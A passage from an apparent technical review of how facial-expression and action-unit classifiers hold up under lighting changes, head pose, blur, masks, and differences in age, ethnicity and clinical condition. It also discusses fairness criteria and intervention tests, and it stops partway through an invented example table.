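For a wrinkle whose walls tilt by 10 degrees, this contrast is 0.03 when the light is 10 degrees off centre and 0.31 when it is 60 degrees off, so moving the light can increase the wrinkle's contrast about tenfold.

Facial lines show up more clearly only when light falls across them. AU1 (inner brows raised) makes horizontal lines on the forehead, which look deeper under a ceiling lamp and almost disappear under a flash beside the lens. AU4 (brows lowered) often makes vertical lines between the brows, which need light from the side. The lines of AU6 (cheeks raised) fan out from the outer corners of the eyes, so a window on the left may bring them out on one side of the face and leave the other side in shadow. Light can also create false signs of an action unit, for instance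 when an overhead lamp makes the permanent forehead lines of an older person at rest look deeper.

There is little evidence on how much this matters for expression or action-unit recognition. Many robustness tests change the brightness of the whole image instead. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor doesn't change the contrast in the formula, so a classifier can pass a brightness test and still fail when the lamp moves.

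*Towards End-to-End Neural Face Authentication in the Wild* (2021) describes a better design, used in identity recognition, in which faces are digitally relit from above, below, left and right. The researchers relit one photograph in each pair and compared the results with those for the unaltered pairs. Their findings do not carry over to expressions, because an identity network should ignore the frown that an action-unit detector needs to detect. For action units, a tester could relight each frame in the same four ways and count how often the output for AU1, AU4 or AU6 changes. The relighting software would have to preserve fine wrinkles, or it would remove the action unit along with the old shadow. Without such a test, it is unknown how much of the performance loss between datasets comes from lighting.

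### Turned and tilted heads

Turning the head by 40 degrees hides part of the far cheek and shortens sideways movements in the image to $\cos 40° = 77$ per cent of their length. Tilting the head up or down is more misleading, because it changes the same vertical distances that action units change. Suppose a person's brow is 20 mm above the eye and 10 mm in front of it. From straight ahead, the gap between them looks 20 mm high. From 20 degrees below the face, it looks $20\cos 20°+10\sin 20° = 22$ mm high, and from 20 degrees above, it looks 15 mm high, so the brows seem to rise or fall although no muscle has moved.

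The FERA 2017 challenge tested action-unit detectors on changes in head pose. Valstar, Sánchez-Lozano and colleagues (2017), in *FERA 2017*, rotated three-dimensional recordings from BP4D and BP4D+ and rendered each one from nine viewpoints. All nine views show the same person at the same moment, so their labels are identical. The organisers' baseline detector tracked 66 facial landmarks and used the distances and angles between them. They trained it only on views 5 and 6, which are close to frontal, and tested it on 30 other people in all nine views.

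Niinuma, Onal Ertugrul and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Design Choices for Deep Facial Action Coding Across Pose*, later trained deep networks on all nine views and tested them on the same people. The F1 scores are averages over ten action units:

| View | Camera | Face | Frames tracked by baseline | Baseline F1 | Deep networks F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below | turned 40° | 73% | 0.401 | 0.618 |
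| 2 | below | turned 20° | 99% | 0.460 | 0.612 |
| 3 | below | not turned | 100% | 0.263 | 0.595 |
| 4 | level | turned 40° | 100% | 0.461 | 0.625 |
| 5 | level | turned 20° | 100% | 0.512 | 0.624 |
| 6 | level | not turned | 100% | 0.506 | 0.620 |
| 7 | above | turned 40° | 85% | 0.416 | 0.603 |
| 8 | above | turned 20° | 99% | 0.457 | 0.596 |
| 9 | above | not turned | 100% | 0.447 | 0.587 |

The camera positions in this table are partly inferred. Both papers list tilts of −40, −20 and 0 degrees and turns of −40, 0 and 40 degrees, but they describe view 6 as frontal, views 4 to 6 as level and views 7 to 9 as seen from above. These descriptions fit the angles only if the tilt and turn lists are swapped.

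The baseline performs worst in view 3, even though the tracker never lost the face there. Valstar and colleagues warn that a tracked face can still have badly placed landmarks. F1 and accuracy together give the share of frames in which the detector correctly reports an action unit, which is $F_1e/(2(1-F_1))$, where $e$ is the share of frames with an error. For AU12, the lip-corner pull, this share is 48 per cent in view 6 and 8 per cent in view 3, although people smiled just as much in both.

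In view 9, which is from above, the baseline almost never reported AU1, as expected from the brow example. But it also reported AU4 less often than it did from the front, even though brows that look lowered should have made it report AU4 more often. So the geometry of the brows can't fully explain these results, and misplaced landmarks probably contributed.

The deep networks do much better, and their scores barely change with the view, largely because they were trained on all the views. Networks that Niinuma and colleagues trained on view 1 alone scored 0.604 on view 1 and 0.446 on view 9, while networks trained on every view scored 0.587 on view 9. Most of the 0.158 drop therefore came from unfamiliarity with view 9, and little of it from missing information. When Niinuma and colleagues left one of the nine views out of training, performance on that view stayed about the same as with all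 nine.

AU15, which pulls the lip corners down, is an exception. It shows in a small area below the lip corners, which is hard to see from above. Networks trained without a view from above lost accuracy on AU15 when tested on one. Even with all nine views in training, F1 for AU15 fell from 0.42 in view 1 to 0.34 in view 9.

Rendered rotations leave out some of what happens when a real person turns away, such as the change in how light falls on the face. Niinuma and colleagues also tested their networks on DISFA, which consists of real video. The average F1 was 0.488 whether they trained on all nine views or on the frontal view alone. Since most faces in DISFA are nearly frontal, this is weak evidence either way about whether training on rendered poses helps with real ones.

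### Blur, compression and low resolution

Blur spreads each point of an image over its neighbours, which hurts narrow features much more than wide ones. If a line has a bell-shaped brightness profile of width $w$ and the blur has width $b$, the line keeps this share of its original contrast:

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+b^2}}$$

A blur of 3 pixels leaves a wrinkle 1 pixel wide with 32 per cent of its contrast and an open mouth 10 pixels wide with 96 per cent. A classifier may still recognise a broad grin after the lines around the eyes have gone. Low resolution has a similar effect. A lip corner that moves 3 pixels in a crop 224 pixels wide moves about 0.6 of a pixel when the crop is 48 pixels wide, the size of a FER2013 image. JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely than coarse detail, and at strong settings it adds visible edges between blocks of pixels, which a network could mistake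 for skin folds.

A corruption benchmark applies such damage to ordinary test images in graded steps. Neo and Chen (2023), in *FER-C*, used 17 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 85 damaged versions of every image. They trained five classifiers on clean images only. The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over all the damaged versions in the "corrupted" columns:

| Classifier | AffectNet, clean | AffectNet, corrupted | RAF-DB, clean | RAF-DB, corrupted |
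|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.4 | 50.4 | 72.6 | 55.2 |
| SCN | 56.9 | 51.2 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| DMUE | 58.8 | 54.5 | 76.5 | 71.7 |
| RUL | 57.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 | 71.4 |
| SwinV2 | 57.8 | 54.0 | 74.6 | 70.2 |

The baseline is 2 points behind SwinV2 on clean RAF-DB images but 15 points behind on corrupted ones, a gap that a buyer could not have predicted from the clean scores. Corruption probably lowers the scores of all five models more than usual, because Neo and Chen left out the random image changes that developers normally apply during training.

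The classifiers also became overconfident. Neo and Chen measured the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For the baseline on RAF-DB, this gap grew from 10 percentage points to 23. Retraining with a different loss function reduced the 23-point gap to 11.

Part of the increase depends on how they labelled the damaged images. They argue that a face nobody can make out should not keep a fully certain label, which seems right. So they gave each corruption a visibility $v$ between 0 and 1, based on how much it changes the pixels, and moved a share $\alpha$ of the label evenly to all $K$ expressions:

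$$\alpha=\left(1-\frac1K\right)(1-v)^2$$

With eight expressions and a visibility of 0.5, a label of 100 per cent "afraid" becomes about 81 per cent "afraid". A classifier that still assigns 100 per cent to one expression then counts as overconfident, even if that expression is "afraid".

Pixel changes are a poor measure of how much expression is lost, though. By this measure, reduced contrast is among the most harmful corruptions and glass blur, which scatters nearby pixels, is among the mildest. But a low-contrast face may keep every facial line, and even a slight blur can erase faint ones. Neo and Chen checked their labels with a user study, which is some reassurance, but having people relabel the damaged images would be a direct alternative.

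The effect of resolution on action-unit detection is hard to separate from other differences between datasets. Niinuma and colleagues suggest that small frames are one reason their networks averaged an F1 of only 0.21 on UNBC, where frames are 320 or 352 pixels wide, compared with 1,024 in the training data. But action units are also rarer in UNBC, and most of the expressions are of pain. Testing the same detector on BP4D+ videos shrunk to several sizes would show how much resolution contributes.

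### Masks and covered eyes

Abate, Cimmino and colleagues (2022), in *The limitations for expression recognition in computer vision introduced by facial masks*, drew surgical masks onto the faces in FER2013 and RAF-DB, and in a second version covered the eyes with a black bar. They tested three classifiers, first after training on normal faces and then after training on faces with the same covering. The accuracies are in per cent:

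| Classifier and dataset | Uncovered | Mask, not in training | Mask, in training | Eye bar, not in training | Eye bar, in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM, RAF-DB | 90.4 | 45.5 | 82.3 | 74.3 | 84.3 |
| Residual Masking Network, FER2013 | 74.1 | 33.0 | 62.0 | 54.5 | 68.5 |
| FER CNNs, FER2013 | 62.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 45.6 | 56.8 |

Masks cut the accuracy of ARM in half, a drop of 45 points. Training on masked faces restored 37 of those points, so most of the drop came from the lack of masked faces in the original training data. The same training restored about 70 per cent of the accuracy lost by the other two classifiers.

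Abate and colleagues conclude that masks are a more severe problem than covered eyes. This is clearly true for classifiers trained on neither. After training on covered faces, however, ARM was 8 points below its normal accuracy with masks and 6 points below it with eye bars. For this classifier, the mouth seems to carry only slightly more information than the eyes, and the much larger initial drop with masks seems to be due more to how different masked faces are from its original training images. The gap is wider for the Residual Masking Network, which was 12 points below its normal accuracy with masks and 6 points below it with eye bars.

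People also recognise emotions less accurately when faces are masked. In *Accuracy and Speed of Emotion Recognition With Face Masks*, participants who looked at pictures of six emotional states identified 85.7 per cent correctly without masks and 73.8 per cent with them. This 12-point drop is about as large as the one that remains for the classifiers after training. The comparison is rough because the pictures were different, but it suggests that a classifier cannot recover all the lost accuracy. In *Facial emotion recognition under face mask occlusion using vision transformers*, Maghari and Telbani (2026) fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer to recognise emotions on masked faces.

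A drawn mask is simpler than a real one, which casts shadows and shifts when its wearer talks. The RAF-DB labels also come from people who could see the whole face. If only the mouth showed disgust, "neutral" is a reasonable prediction for the masked face, but the test counts it as an error.

Covering a smaller part of the face can have little effect on recognition. Niinuma and colleagues made occlusion sensitivity maps with a patch that covered about 4 per cent of the image. In frontal views, their detector could still find AU12 with much of the mouth covered, because it could use the rest of the face. A detector can't do this for an action unit that shows in only one small place.

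### How to read a severity curve

A severity curve plots accuracy against the amount of damage. In *Rethinking Occlusion in FER*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) covered 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the RAF-DB test images with artificial masks and tested nine classifiers. Here are the accuracies of five, in per cent. POSTER V2 is the POSTER++ network from the cross-dataset tests, and ORSANet is Zhai and colleagues' own.

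| Classifier | 0% covered | 10% | 20% | 30% | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORSANet | 92.3 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 8.3 |
| POSTER V2 | 92.2 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 82.2 | 10.1 |
| CLIPER | 91.6 | 88.6 | 85.9 | 81.7 | 9.9 |
| Face2Exp | 88.5 | 88.1 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 7.8 |
| EfficientFace | 88.4 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 7.4 |

ORSANet's curve is the highest at 30 per cent covering, so it is the best choice for faces covered to that extent. The slope of a curve shows instead how much a classifier's performance falls as more of the face is covered. Zhai and colleagues write that ORSANet has the smallest drop, but EfficientFace and Face2Exp both lose less, although they start about 4 points lower and so have less to lose.

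The loss also varies from step to step. EfficientFace loses only 0.4 points at the first step and then 3 to 4 points at each of the next two. A test that stopped at 10 per cent would have made it look almost unaffected. POSTER V2 loses nearly twice as much at the last step as at either of the first two, so extrapolating from the milder levels would have overestimated its performance at 30 per cent. Severity levels have no common unit across corruptions, so level 3 blur is not necessarily as severe as level 3 JPEG compression.

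Averages over a whole benchmark can hide a complete failure on one expression. Disgust makes up about 1.5 per cent of FER2013, so a classifier that stopped recognising it under motion blur would lose at most 1.5 points of accuracy on the blurred images. The loss would be less than 0.1 points when averaged with 16 other corruptions that did not affect disgust. Macro F1 would fall further, but a drop in the F1 score for disgust from 0.7 to zero under one of the 17 corruptions would still lower the benchmark average by only 0.006.

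Accuracy can rise even when a detector almost stops reporting an action unit. From the front, the FERA 2017 baseline falsely reported AU1 in more than half of all frames, and its accuracy was 44 per cent. From above, in view 9, it hardly ever reported AU1, and its accuracy was 93 per cent because AU1 is rare. F1 fell from 0.17 to 0.005. Abate and colleagues report recall as well as accuracy, but they apparently weighted each expression by how common it is, and recall weighted this way equals accuracy by definition. A separate curve for each expression or action unit would show these failures and would need no new experiments.

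### Whether artificial damage predicts natural damage

Artificial corruption makes it easy to change one factor at a time, but developers mostly want to know how classifiers handle hands, scarves and sunglasses in real photographs. Zhai and colleagues tested the same nine classifiers on the naturally covered faces in the RAF-DB test set. ORSANet was again first, with 87.8 per cent, and Face2Exp was again last, with 84.5. The ranking was nearly the same as under artificial corruption, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical order.

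This is weaker evidence for artificial tests than it looks, because the classifiers' ranking by accuracy on the ordinary test set has a correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on naturally covered faces. The better classifiers are better on all the tests, so covering faces artificially adds little information beyond ordinary accuracy. After controlling for ordinary accuracy, the correlation between the artificial and natural scores is about 0.7, or about 0.4 without ORSANet. With eight or nine classifiers, a correlation of 0.4 could easily be chance.

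Zhai and colleagues also built a new dataset, Occlu-FER, from web photographs and covered faces in existing datasets. POSTER V2 ranked third of nine models under artificial covering but sixth on Occlu-FER, while CLIPER rose from fourth to second. Zhai and colleagues suggest that CLIPER, which also learns from text, benefited from the gestures and surroundings visible in these pictures. The changes in rank may also be due to chance, because all nine Occlu-FER scores lie between 65.8 and 68.1 per cent, and with 880 test images each score has a margin of error of about ±3 points.

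So the evidence doesn't clearly show that robustness to artificial covering predicts robustness to natural covering beyond what ordinary accuracy already predicts. The experiments above include no matching natural test for blur, brightness or rendered head turns. Researchers could usefully film the same people making the same expressions, either with a good camera and a poor one or under a moving lamp, and check whether the classifiers whose performance drops least under the artificial changes also drop least under the real ones.

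## Performance across ages, ethnic groups and clinical conditions

If a hospital uses a detector trained on university students to analyse infants or patients with Parkinson's disease, all three kinds of distribution shift can occur at once. The images change because resting faces differ. *Infant AFAR* notes that infants have larger eyes relative to their faces, smaller jaws and smoother, less wrinkled skin. Older people have permanent lines where younger people have them only during an expression. Dark skin reflects less light, so it can contrast poorly with a dark background. Base rates change because some people move their faces less often or less strongly. Annotators may also label the same movement differently across groups, as Chen and Joo found for younger and older people.

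### Who is in the training data

About 77 per cent of the people in RAF-DB are Caucasian, 15 per cent Asian and 8 per cent African-American. AffectNet has no labels for age, gender or race, so researchers have to estimate them with software. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) estimated these attributes for AffectNet, RAF-DB, FER2013 and ExpW, and found that people aged 16 to 53 were the most common in all four.

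Hosseini and colleagues also combined seven measures into a bias score, which ranked race as the largest problem in every dataset. This ranking is doubtful because two of the measures contradict each other. By one, knowing a person's race removes about 90 per cent of the uncertainty about the expression label, but by another, the share of a given expression differs by only about 3 percentage points between two racial groups. They mention subtracting the first measure from 1, which would make a weak link look strong.

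For action units, Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022), in *Female, white, 27?*, examined nine datasets with 526 people in total. Four coders estimated each person's age, gender and ethnicity by eye wherever the dataset did not supply them, and noted glasses and beards. They agreed almost perfectly on gender and well on age, but less well on ethnicity. The average age was 27, and 71 per cent of the frames showed people between 20 and 30. Euro-Americans made up 62 per cent of frames, Asians 16, African-Americans 11 and Hispanics 11. In the training data for one of the detectors that Pahl and colleagues tested, all the frames of African-American women came from two women.

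### Action-unit detection by age and ethnicity

Pahl and colleagues then tested two detectors, OpenFace and NISL2020, on datasets they had not been trained on. The F1 scores below are averaged over three action units for NISL2020 and five for OpenFace, and the test datasets differ, so the two detectors' scores cannot be compared.

| Age | NISL2020, people | NISL2020, F1 | OpenFace, people | OpenFace, F1 |
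|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 13 | 0.72 | 18 | 0.39 |
| 15–24 | 166 | 0.62 | 96 | 0.37 |
| 25–34 | 219 | 0.60 | 34 | 0.38 |
| 35–44 | 23 | 0.57 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 45–54 | 9 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 55–64 | 9 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 65–74 | 5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 75–84 | 1 | 0.22 | – | – |

Both detectors did best on people under 35 and much worse on older people, and Pahl and colleagues call age the strongest bias they found. The samples are small, however, and OpenFace's decline after 35 is based on eight people. The NISL2020 results include more older people, but most of them come from UNBC, the dataset of patients with shoulder pain, which has low-quality video. All 13 children in the NISL2020 results come from ERIK, which has excellent video.

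UNBC's low base rates also reduce F1. For AU6 (cheeks raised), a detector that finds 80 per cent of cases and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of other frames would have an F1 of 0.84 in BP4D+ and 0.62 in UNBC. Base rates could therefore explain much of the drop in NISL2020's F1 for AU6, from 0.74 for people aged 25 to 34 to 0.44 for those aged 45 to 54. These detectors work badly on the older people in these datasets, but the study cannot show how much of that is due to age.

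The effect of ethnicity depended on the detector. OpenFace had its highest F1 on African-Americans (0.45) and a lower one on Asians (0.30), while NISL2020 scored highest on Asians (0.64) and lowest on African-Americans (0.54). OpenFace's ranking of the groups could easily be chance, because its test data included only seven Asian people. The repeated splits of BP4D+ described earlier gave a margin of ±0.065 for a single action unit with about 47 people in each fold, and with seven people the margin would be roughly ±0.17.

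The difference was much larger in face detection, which NISL2020 does before it looks for action units. Its detector, MTCNN, found 49 per cent of the African-American faces and 95 per cent of all others. In BP4D, which has soft light and a dark blue background, it found 20 per cent of the faces of African-American women and 7 per cent of those of African-American men, but more than 98 per cent of the rest. In GFT, where the background is bright, it found 86 per cent of African-American and 94 per cent of Euro-American faces. The failure therefore comes mostly from dark skin combined with a dark background, and brighter rooms would prevent much of it. When Pahl and colleagues counted every missed face as wrong on every action unit, F1 for African-Americans fell from 0.54 to 0.18. This scoring is harsh, since a missed face produces no output at all, but leaving missed faces out of the score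 hides the problem completely.

Gender differences were small and went in opposite directions for the two detectors, and beards made no clear difference. Glasses reduced NISL2020's F1 for AU4 (brows lowered) from 0.31 to 0.09, although only 18 people wore them.

Test results broken down by country are hard to find. *AFFDEX 2.0* (2022), a paper by the product's developer, describes about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching advertisements. The new version improved on the old one for every demographic group, by about 8 to 9 per cent for African and South Asian faces. Gains of that size suggest that the old version served these groups poorly, but they do not show how well the new one performs in any particular country.

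### Infants

*Infant AFAR* tests whether detectors trained on adults work on infants. The researchers used two datasets. MIAMI contains 43 four-month-olds facing their mothers, who at one point stop responding to them. CLOCK contains 80 thirteen-month-olds who watch soap bubbles or have a toy taken away, and 44 of them have a condition that makes the face asymmetrical. The table gives the AUC of detectors trained on different people:

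| Test | Trained on adults | Trained on the other infant dataset | Trained on the same infant dataset | Trained on adults, then on both infant datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4, MIAMI | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| AU6, MIAMI | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AU12, MIAMI | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AU4, CLOCK | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| AU6, CLOCK | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| AU12, CLOCK | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

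The researchers conclude that nobody should use an adult detector on infants without first testing it on them. This is sound advice, but the table does not show that age is the main obstacle. The adult detector averaged 0.78, slightly better than the 0.76 of detectors trained on the other infant dataset, so performance fell about as much between infant datasets as it did from adults to infants. However, the adult detector had the advantage of training on 350 people, far more than either infant dataset contains.

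OpenFace, also trained on adults, over-reported one action unit in particular, AU4 (brow lowering). The published agreement scores imply that it reported AU4 in about 62 per cent of the MIAMI frames, while human coders saw it in 10 per cent. OpenFace apparently misreads the proportions of a resting infant face as lowered brows. The other adult-trained detector had this problem much less, so training on adults does not inevitably cause it.

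### Older adults

Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, trained three kinds of network on AffectNet and tested them on children, adults under 60 and people over 60. Their best network had an average F1 of 0.78 for children, 0.84 for adults and 0.75 for older people. All three networks often labelled neutral older faces as sad or angry. With children they made the opposite error, labelling sad or angry faces as neutral. Giving more weight to under-represented ages in training shrank the gap between adults and older people from 0.092 to 0.038, which suggests that a shortage of older faces causes part of the gap. However, all the older faces came from one dataset, FACES, while those of the other groups came from several.

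*Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing age groups within FACES, where 171 adults each posed the same six expressions twice in the same light. Five published classifiers, three trained on RAF-DB and two on AffectNet, were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on the 57 people aged 69 to 80 than on the 58 aged 19 to 31. The most accurate classifier fell from 92 per cent on the younger group to 78 per cent on the older group.

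People find these older faces harder too. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from young to older faces. The classifiers could not output "surprise" here because the human raters did not have that option.

| Expression | AffectNet classifiers | RAF-DB classifiers | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
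| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| All | −11.7 | −16.3 | −8.6 |

Wang concludes that most of the gap lies in the models. The bottom row alone would not support this, since the human loss is about three quarters of the AffectNet classifiers' loss and half of the RAF-DB classifiers'. Better evidence is that people and classifiers fail on different faces. The AffectNet classifiers misread 56 per cent of the older neutral faces that at least 90 per cent of raters had got right. In a care home, neutral faces are the worst ones to misread, because people's faces are at rest most of the time and the classifier would report sadness or anger that people do not see.

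To locate the fault, Wang kept each network's features and trained only a new final layer, using 36 people from FACES. After training on young people, the new layers were 11 to 21 points less accurate on older people than on young ones. After training on older people, the difference was at most about 4 points. The features therefore contain enough information to classify older faces, but the final layer does not use it. The photographs of young and older people came from the same studio, so a lack of older faces in training is enough to produce a large gap, even without differences in cameras or lighting.

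Wrinkles could still plausibly explain why networks trained on young people are less accurate on older people, although Wang considers that explanation contradicted. Wang trained a simple classifier on how far facial landmarks moved from their positions in each person's neutral photograph, which leaves wrinkles out. When tested on older people, this classifier was only 2.9 points less accurate if trained on young people rather than older people. For the networks' final layers, the same difference was 6 to 14 points. Something other than movement seems to cause the networks' larger drop, and permanent lines are an obvious candidate. The comparison is loose, because the landmark classifier did not have to recognise neutral faces.

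How the software crops the face can matter more than age. When Wang left a wider margin around each face, the RAF-DB classifiers lost 26 to 44 points on young people, and two of them no longer recognised any happy faces. The age gap, averaged over the five classifiers, stayed between 12 and 14 points at every margin.

### Parkinson's disease and dementia

Parkinson's disease stiffens the face. According to *Motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease*, a review, patients blink less, and when they smile their lip corners move more slowly and less far. In *Dynamic Facial Expressions Analysis Based Parkinson's Disease Auxiliary Diagnosis*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on film clips of four expressions and tested it on videos of people performing expressions on request. The network identified the expression correctly in 80.9 per cent of the videos of 76 healthy people and 58.2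 per cent of the videos of 97 patients.

The test scored the network against the expression each person was asked to make, so the 23-point gap does not measure how often the network misread patients' faces. If a patient tries to look angry and the brows barely move, "neutral" accurately describes the face, but the test counts it as wrong. Huang and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that patients have difficulty making expressions, and use it to help diagnose the disease. To determine how often the network was wrong, trained coders would have to record which movements were visible.

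Men also made up a larger share of the patients (47 per cent) than of the healthy group (29 per cent), and the paper gives no ages. Age or sex could therefore explain part of any difference in accuracy between such groups. In *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*, which compared 34 patients with 36 healthy people, a model using only age and sex distinguished patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the best model based on facial movement.

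Dementia may raise or lower the base rate of facial expressions. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a review, describes several studies in which patients showed less facial expression and one in which, after adjustment for apathy, people with greater cognitive deficits showed more. A developer therefore cannot simply lower the threshold for all patients with dementia.

### What a gap between groups proves

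A classifier can be less accurate on one group without treating any face differently. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of smiling faces and 60 per cent of all others, whoever the person is. If 60 per cent of the pictures of one group show smiles and only 20 per cent of the other's do, its accuracy will be 81 per cent for the first group and 67 per cent for the second. The remedy is to compare the groups within each kind of facial movement and then combine the results with the same weights for both:

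$$\tilde A_g=\sum_c w_c\,a_{g,c}$$

Here $a_{g,c}$ is the accuracy for group $g$ on faces with action units $c$, and the weights $w_c$ are the same for every group. In the example, the 14-point gap disappears.

In Chen and Joo's data from RAF-DB, annotators labelled 63 per cent of men and 79 per cent of women with raised cheeks (AU6) as happy, a gap of 15 points. Also matching on pulled lip corners (AU12) reduced the gap to the 10 points reported earlier. Their figures imply that about 82 per cent of the women with raised cheeks also had pulled lip corners, compared with 69 per cent of the men, so part of the original gap came from a real difference in facial movement. In AffectNet and ExpW, matching on the second action unit likewise removed about two fifths of the gap.

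Matching requires action-unit labels that are equally accurate for all groups. OpenFace's labels would be a poor choice for infants because it makes errors on their brows. Wang avoided action-unit detectors by measuring how much the pixels in each part of the face changed from the person's neutral photograph. Among faces with similar amounts of change, the classifiers still got older people wrong 1.3 to 2.4 times as often as younger people, so weaker expressions do not explain the age gap. Lighting and exposure did not explain it either.

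Researchers can also match samples too closely. Comparing only smiles of equal strength would remove the main effect of Parkinson's disease on the face. The result would show whether the classifier treats equal movements equally, which is useful to a developer looking for a fault. A hospital would also need the unmatched result, because its Parkinson's patients will have weak smiles.

### Whether accuracy should be equal

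Even with perfect labels, researchers disagree about what should be equal between groups. *FairSSL* (2025) lists equal accuracy as one of several criteria. Equal opportunity requires the detector to find the same share of real cases in each group, and equalised odds also requires the same false-alarm rate. Demographic parity requires the detector to report the action unit equally often in each group. Predictive parity requires the detector's reports to be correct equally often in each group.

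These criteria conflict when base rates differ. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of smiles and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of other frames, in both a healthy group and a group of patients who smile less:

| | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a smile | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 89% |
| Frames reported as smiling | 38% | 17% |
| Reports of a smile that are correct | 84% | 47% |

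The detector satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, but not the other criteria. It is more accurate for the patients, yet more than half of the smiles it detects in them are false positives. For its detections to be equally reliable across groups while it still finds 80 per cent of smiles, its false-alarm rate for patients would have to fall from 10 per cent to 1.7 per cent. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) proves that, unless predictions are perfect, equalised odds and predictive parity can hold together only if the base rates are equal.

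*Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) argues against demographic parity because a classifier would have to make mistakes to satisfy it when the groups' true rates differ. If patients smile less often than healthy people, for example, a detector would have to report smiles that patients didn't make or miss some that healthy people did. The paper favours equalised odds, while *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) uses equal opportunity. Hosseini and colleagues average four criteria, including demographic parity, into one score, so even a perfect classifier would appear biased if the groups smiled at different rates.

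An advantage of demographic parity is that it does not depend on the labels. If annotators call women happy more readily than men, a classifier that copies them can satisfy equalised odds perfectly. A parity check would reveal this bias, but only on a test set where men and women are known to smile equally often, such as one with posed expressions. Where the groups' behaviour differs, as with Parkinson's disease, the choice of fairness criterion depends more on how the system is used. Equal detection rates matter most if a missed expression of pain leaves a patient untreated, but if staff act on every alarm, the priority is reliable reports. Checking either criterion requires each group's detection rate, false-alarm rate and base rate, so published F1 scores are not enough.

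## Changing one property of a face: how the test works and what it found for facial symmetry

It can be hard to find out why a classifier fails on a group of people, such as patients with facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles that usually affects one side. When a patient smiles, one half of the face may hardly move, which makes the smile both lopsided and weaker overall. The hospital may also have filmed its patients with a different camera from the one used for healthy people. Any of these differences could lower a classifier's accuracy, and matching cannot separate their effects if every patient has all three. A tester who controls the face directly can make one half move less while keeping the person, camera and lighting the same.

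### Designing an intervention test

Judea Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what tends to occur together, such as whether classifiers give lopsided faces lower scores for happiness. Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as making a face lopsided while leaving everything else unchanged. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a single case, such as whether the classifier would have called a patient happy if her smile had been symmetrical. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one (*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, 2026). More photographs of patients therefore cannot show how symmetry affects a classifier's output unless researchers add assumptions about the other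 differences between patients and healthy people.

Before running an intervention test, the tester chooses a property and writes down how each output should respond, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards. The expected response is easy to decide for the direction of the light, which should change no output, and for raised lip corners, which should change only AU12.

Symmetry is a less obvious case. A lopsided smile is still a smile, so a classifier should still label it "happy" and a detector should still report AU12, but asymmetry does affect how people judge expressions. In *The Influence of Facial Asymmetry on Genuineness Judgment* (Delor, D'Hondt and Philippot, 2021), 35 women students judged symmetrical expressions on artificial faces to be more genuine than asymmetrical ones. In *Dynamic properties of successful smiles*, Helwig, Sohre and colleagues (2017) asked 802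 visitors to a state fair to rate animated smiles, some of which started up to a fifth of a second late on the left side. They concluded that symmetrical timing contributes to a successful smile, along with the shape of the mouth. Neither result means that people stop seeing a lopsided smile as a smile, so a classifier's confidence might reasonably fall a little while its label stays the same. However, a classifier with a "contempt" category might be right to switch to it from "happy" when half of the mouth stops moving, because psychologists commonly describe contempt as a tightening of one lip corner.

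The tester then makes pairs of images that differ only in the chosen property. *CounterFace* (2024), a dataset of synthetic faces for testing face recognition, sets three requirements for these pairs. The changed face must look natural and still show the same person (validity), the intended property must have changed (correctness), and nothing else may have changed (specificity). The tester can photograph the same person twice, render a three-dimensional face model, or edit a photograph with a generative image model. Rendering gives the most control, but the faces look less real.

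The comparison also needs a sham edit, which puts the image through the same processing without changing anything relevant. Cropping, resizing and resaving a photograph alters its pixels slightly, which alone can change the label of a face that is borderline between two expressions. If the real edit changes no more labels than the sham, the property probably had little effect on them. Rendering the same face again produces an identical image, so a better sham for rendered faces is an irrelevant change of similar size, such as a change to the shape of the ears.

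### Counting changed answers

In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 faces before and after an edit that should not matter:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong before the edit | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

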